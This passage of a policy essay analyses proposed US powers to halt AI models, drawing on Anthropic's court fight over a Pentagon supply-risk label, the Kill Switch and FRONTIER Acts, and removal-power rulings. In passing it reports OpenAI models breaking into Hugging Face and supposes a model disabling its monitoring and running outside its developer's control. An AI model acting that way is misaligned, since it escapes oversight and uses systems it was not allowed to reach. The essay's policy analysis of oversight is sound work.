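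Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two rulings conflict on motive. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin found that it wouldn't have gone so far without the public criticism. The refusal clearly mattered, but Lin's account is more convincing because it also explains the memo's complaints about the press and the ban on unrelated business.

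On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

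### Buying a model and banning one

The case is limited evidence about halt powers because Hegseth was using laws on government purchasing. He didn't stop Anthropic from training Claude or selling it to the public. He also complained that the company restricted its model too much, whereas a halt power is for models that are too dangerous. Courts usually give officials more freedom to choose suppliers than to regulate a business, so a judge might examine a halt order more skeptically.

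But the dispute shows what officials may do with a loosely worded security power when they are angry with a company. At the May hearing, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is a black box, and every developer shapes its next model through training. If those facts are enough to make a company a risk, officials can choose which company to punish. The Kill Switch Act's broad definition of loss of control could give a Homeland Security Secretary similar freedom.

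The dispute also tested some safeguards that Congress might include in a halt power. The law in Lin's case required Hegseth to consult other officials, find that no less intrusive measure would work, and notify congressional committees. He sent the committees letters, but nothing in the record explained which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The requirements didn't prevent the designation, but they helped Lin overturn it.

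Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict. Even on an expedited schedule, it did not decide the case until September, 200 days after Anthropic filed it. The Kill Switch Act would send every challenge to the D.C. Circuit, so a company's model might stay offline for as long.

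### An official who never gives the order

The opposite worry is that a president or secretary who wants AI to advance quickly would leave a dangerous model running. Trump has dismissed the industry's warnings as a "hoax," and a secretary who agreed with him would have little reason to issue an order. The departments also have other goals, since Commerce promotes American business and Energy wants powerful AI for scientific research. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

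Officials can also hesitate when they are not hostile to regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days after China did, although the plane was American and the FAA had certified it.

The June export controls are evidence against the simplest version of this worry, because an administration that opposed mandatory licensing still took Fable 5 offline. But the administration was already fighting that company, and it isn't known to have issued a similar order against OpenAI after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI locked the main model away itself and export controls are a poor fit for a model nobody outside the company can use. Still, the contrast shows that the same official could be too harsh with one company and too lenient with another.

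Suppose Halden, the invented company, and a rival each report that a model has disabled its monitoring. Halden's chief executive has criticized the president, and the rival's has praised him. The Secretary shuts down Halden's model and does nothing about the rival's. Halden can ask a court to lift the order. Forcing the Secretary to act against the rival would be much harder, because the Kill Switch Act provides only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action, unless Congress has given the agency standards to follow.

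Congress might not even learn about the rival's incident. The bill requires a report to Congress only after the Secretary has issued an order.

### Can Congress make an agency independent?

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2023 framework called for an "independent oversight body" to license AI developers. For decades, Congress tried to insulate some agencies from politics by giving them several leaders whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Since 2023, the Supreme Court has made this kind of independence much harder to create.

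On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them from removal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the officials who use it. In the majority's view, an agency uses executive power when it enforces an act of Congress against private parties.

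A president could almost certainly dismiss the commissioners of an agency that had the power to order companies to stop training or deploying models, even if Congress called the agency independent and gave them fixed terms.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court kept the protections for Fed governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would not have.

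The Court left open whether Congress can still restrict the firing of lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints. Congress could try to protect the scientists who run the tests in this way, so that a president couldn't easily replace them to get a different result. A politically appointed official would still decide whether to act on the scientists' findings, but would find it harder to hide those findings if the law required publication.

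Congress can also set a commission's voting rules. Requiring a supermajority to halt a model would prevent some misuse but make it easier to do nothing. Suppose a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes for a halt. The president's party could not halt a critic's model on its own. But a president who opposed all halts could dismiss two members and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three could not halt any model.

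The ruling is also a reason to draft the power carefully the first time. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto any attempt to take power away from these agencies. If Congress gave the executive branch too broad a halt power, narrowing it might require a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

### Which safeguards meet which worry

Most of the safeguards in the current proposals address misuse:

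| Safeguard | Against political misuse | Against failure to act |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Some help, before the official takes office | Some help, but an empty post can delay action |
| Consultation | Weak if everyone consulted serves the president | Weak, and it can slow an order |
| Reports to Congress | Some help, after the order | None unless reports cover decisions not to act |
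| Time limits on orders | Strong | None |
| Judicial review of orders | Strong if the court acts quickly | None |

Senate confirmation would matter most for a new post. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so they could ask a nominee for Commerce's new Under Secretary when he or she would halt a model. But the Kill Switch Act and section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to a cabinet secretary, and the Senate would not vote again on a secretary already in office.

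Consulting people with useful knowledge can improve a decision. The Kill Switch Act requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Pentagon, even though the military might be using the model. Katsas warned of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and a halt order could cause the same problem. Consultation adds little as a political check because the president can dismiss both officials.

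Time limits and court review would protect companies from unjustified orders, but neither would make a reluctant Commerce Secretary act. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against Halden would expire unless the Secretary made a new finding, so officials couldn't keep the company offline indefinitely out of spite. A judge who had to confirm an order within days could stop a baseless one sooner.

Congress would need different rules to guard against inaction. It could require the Secretary to decide within a few days of a serious incident report and to explain to Congress in writing any decision not to act. It could also replace "may" with "shall" for the clearest cases, such as a model operating outside its developer's control on other people's computers. That would give judges a standard to enforce, which they usually lack under *Heckler*. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would let a second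 agency go to court against an Administrator who wasn't cautious enough, although that agency might also answer to the president. Congress could give state attorneys general the same right, since the president can't dismiss them.

The Commerce Department would be the best of the proposed bodies, provided Congress adds checks on its Secretary's decisions. It already has people who test frontier models, and it could ask the Energy Department's laboratories for help with weapons risks. But its Secretary has as much reason as any other cabinet member to please the president, so Congress should require a judge to confirm each halt within days and let the states challenge a refusal to act.
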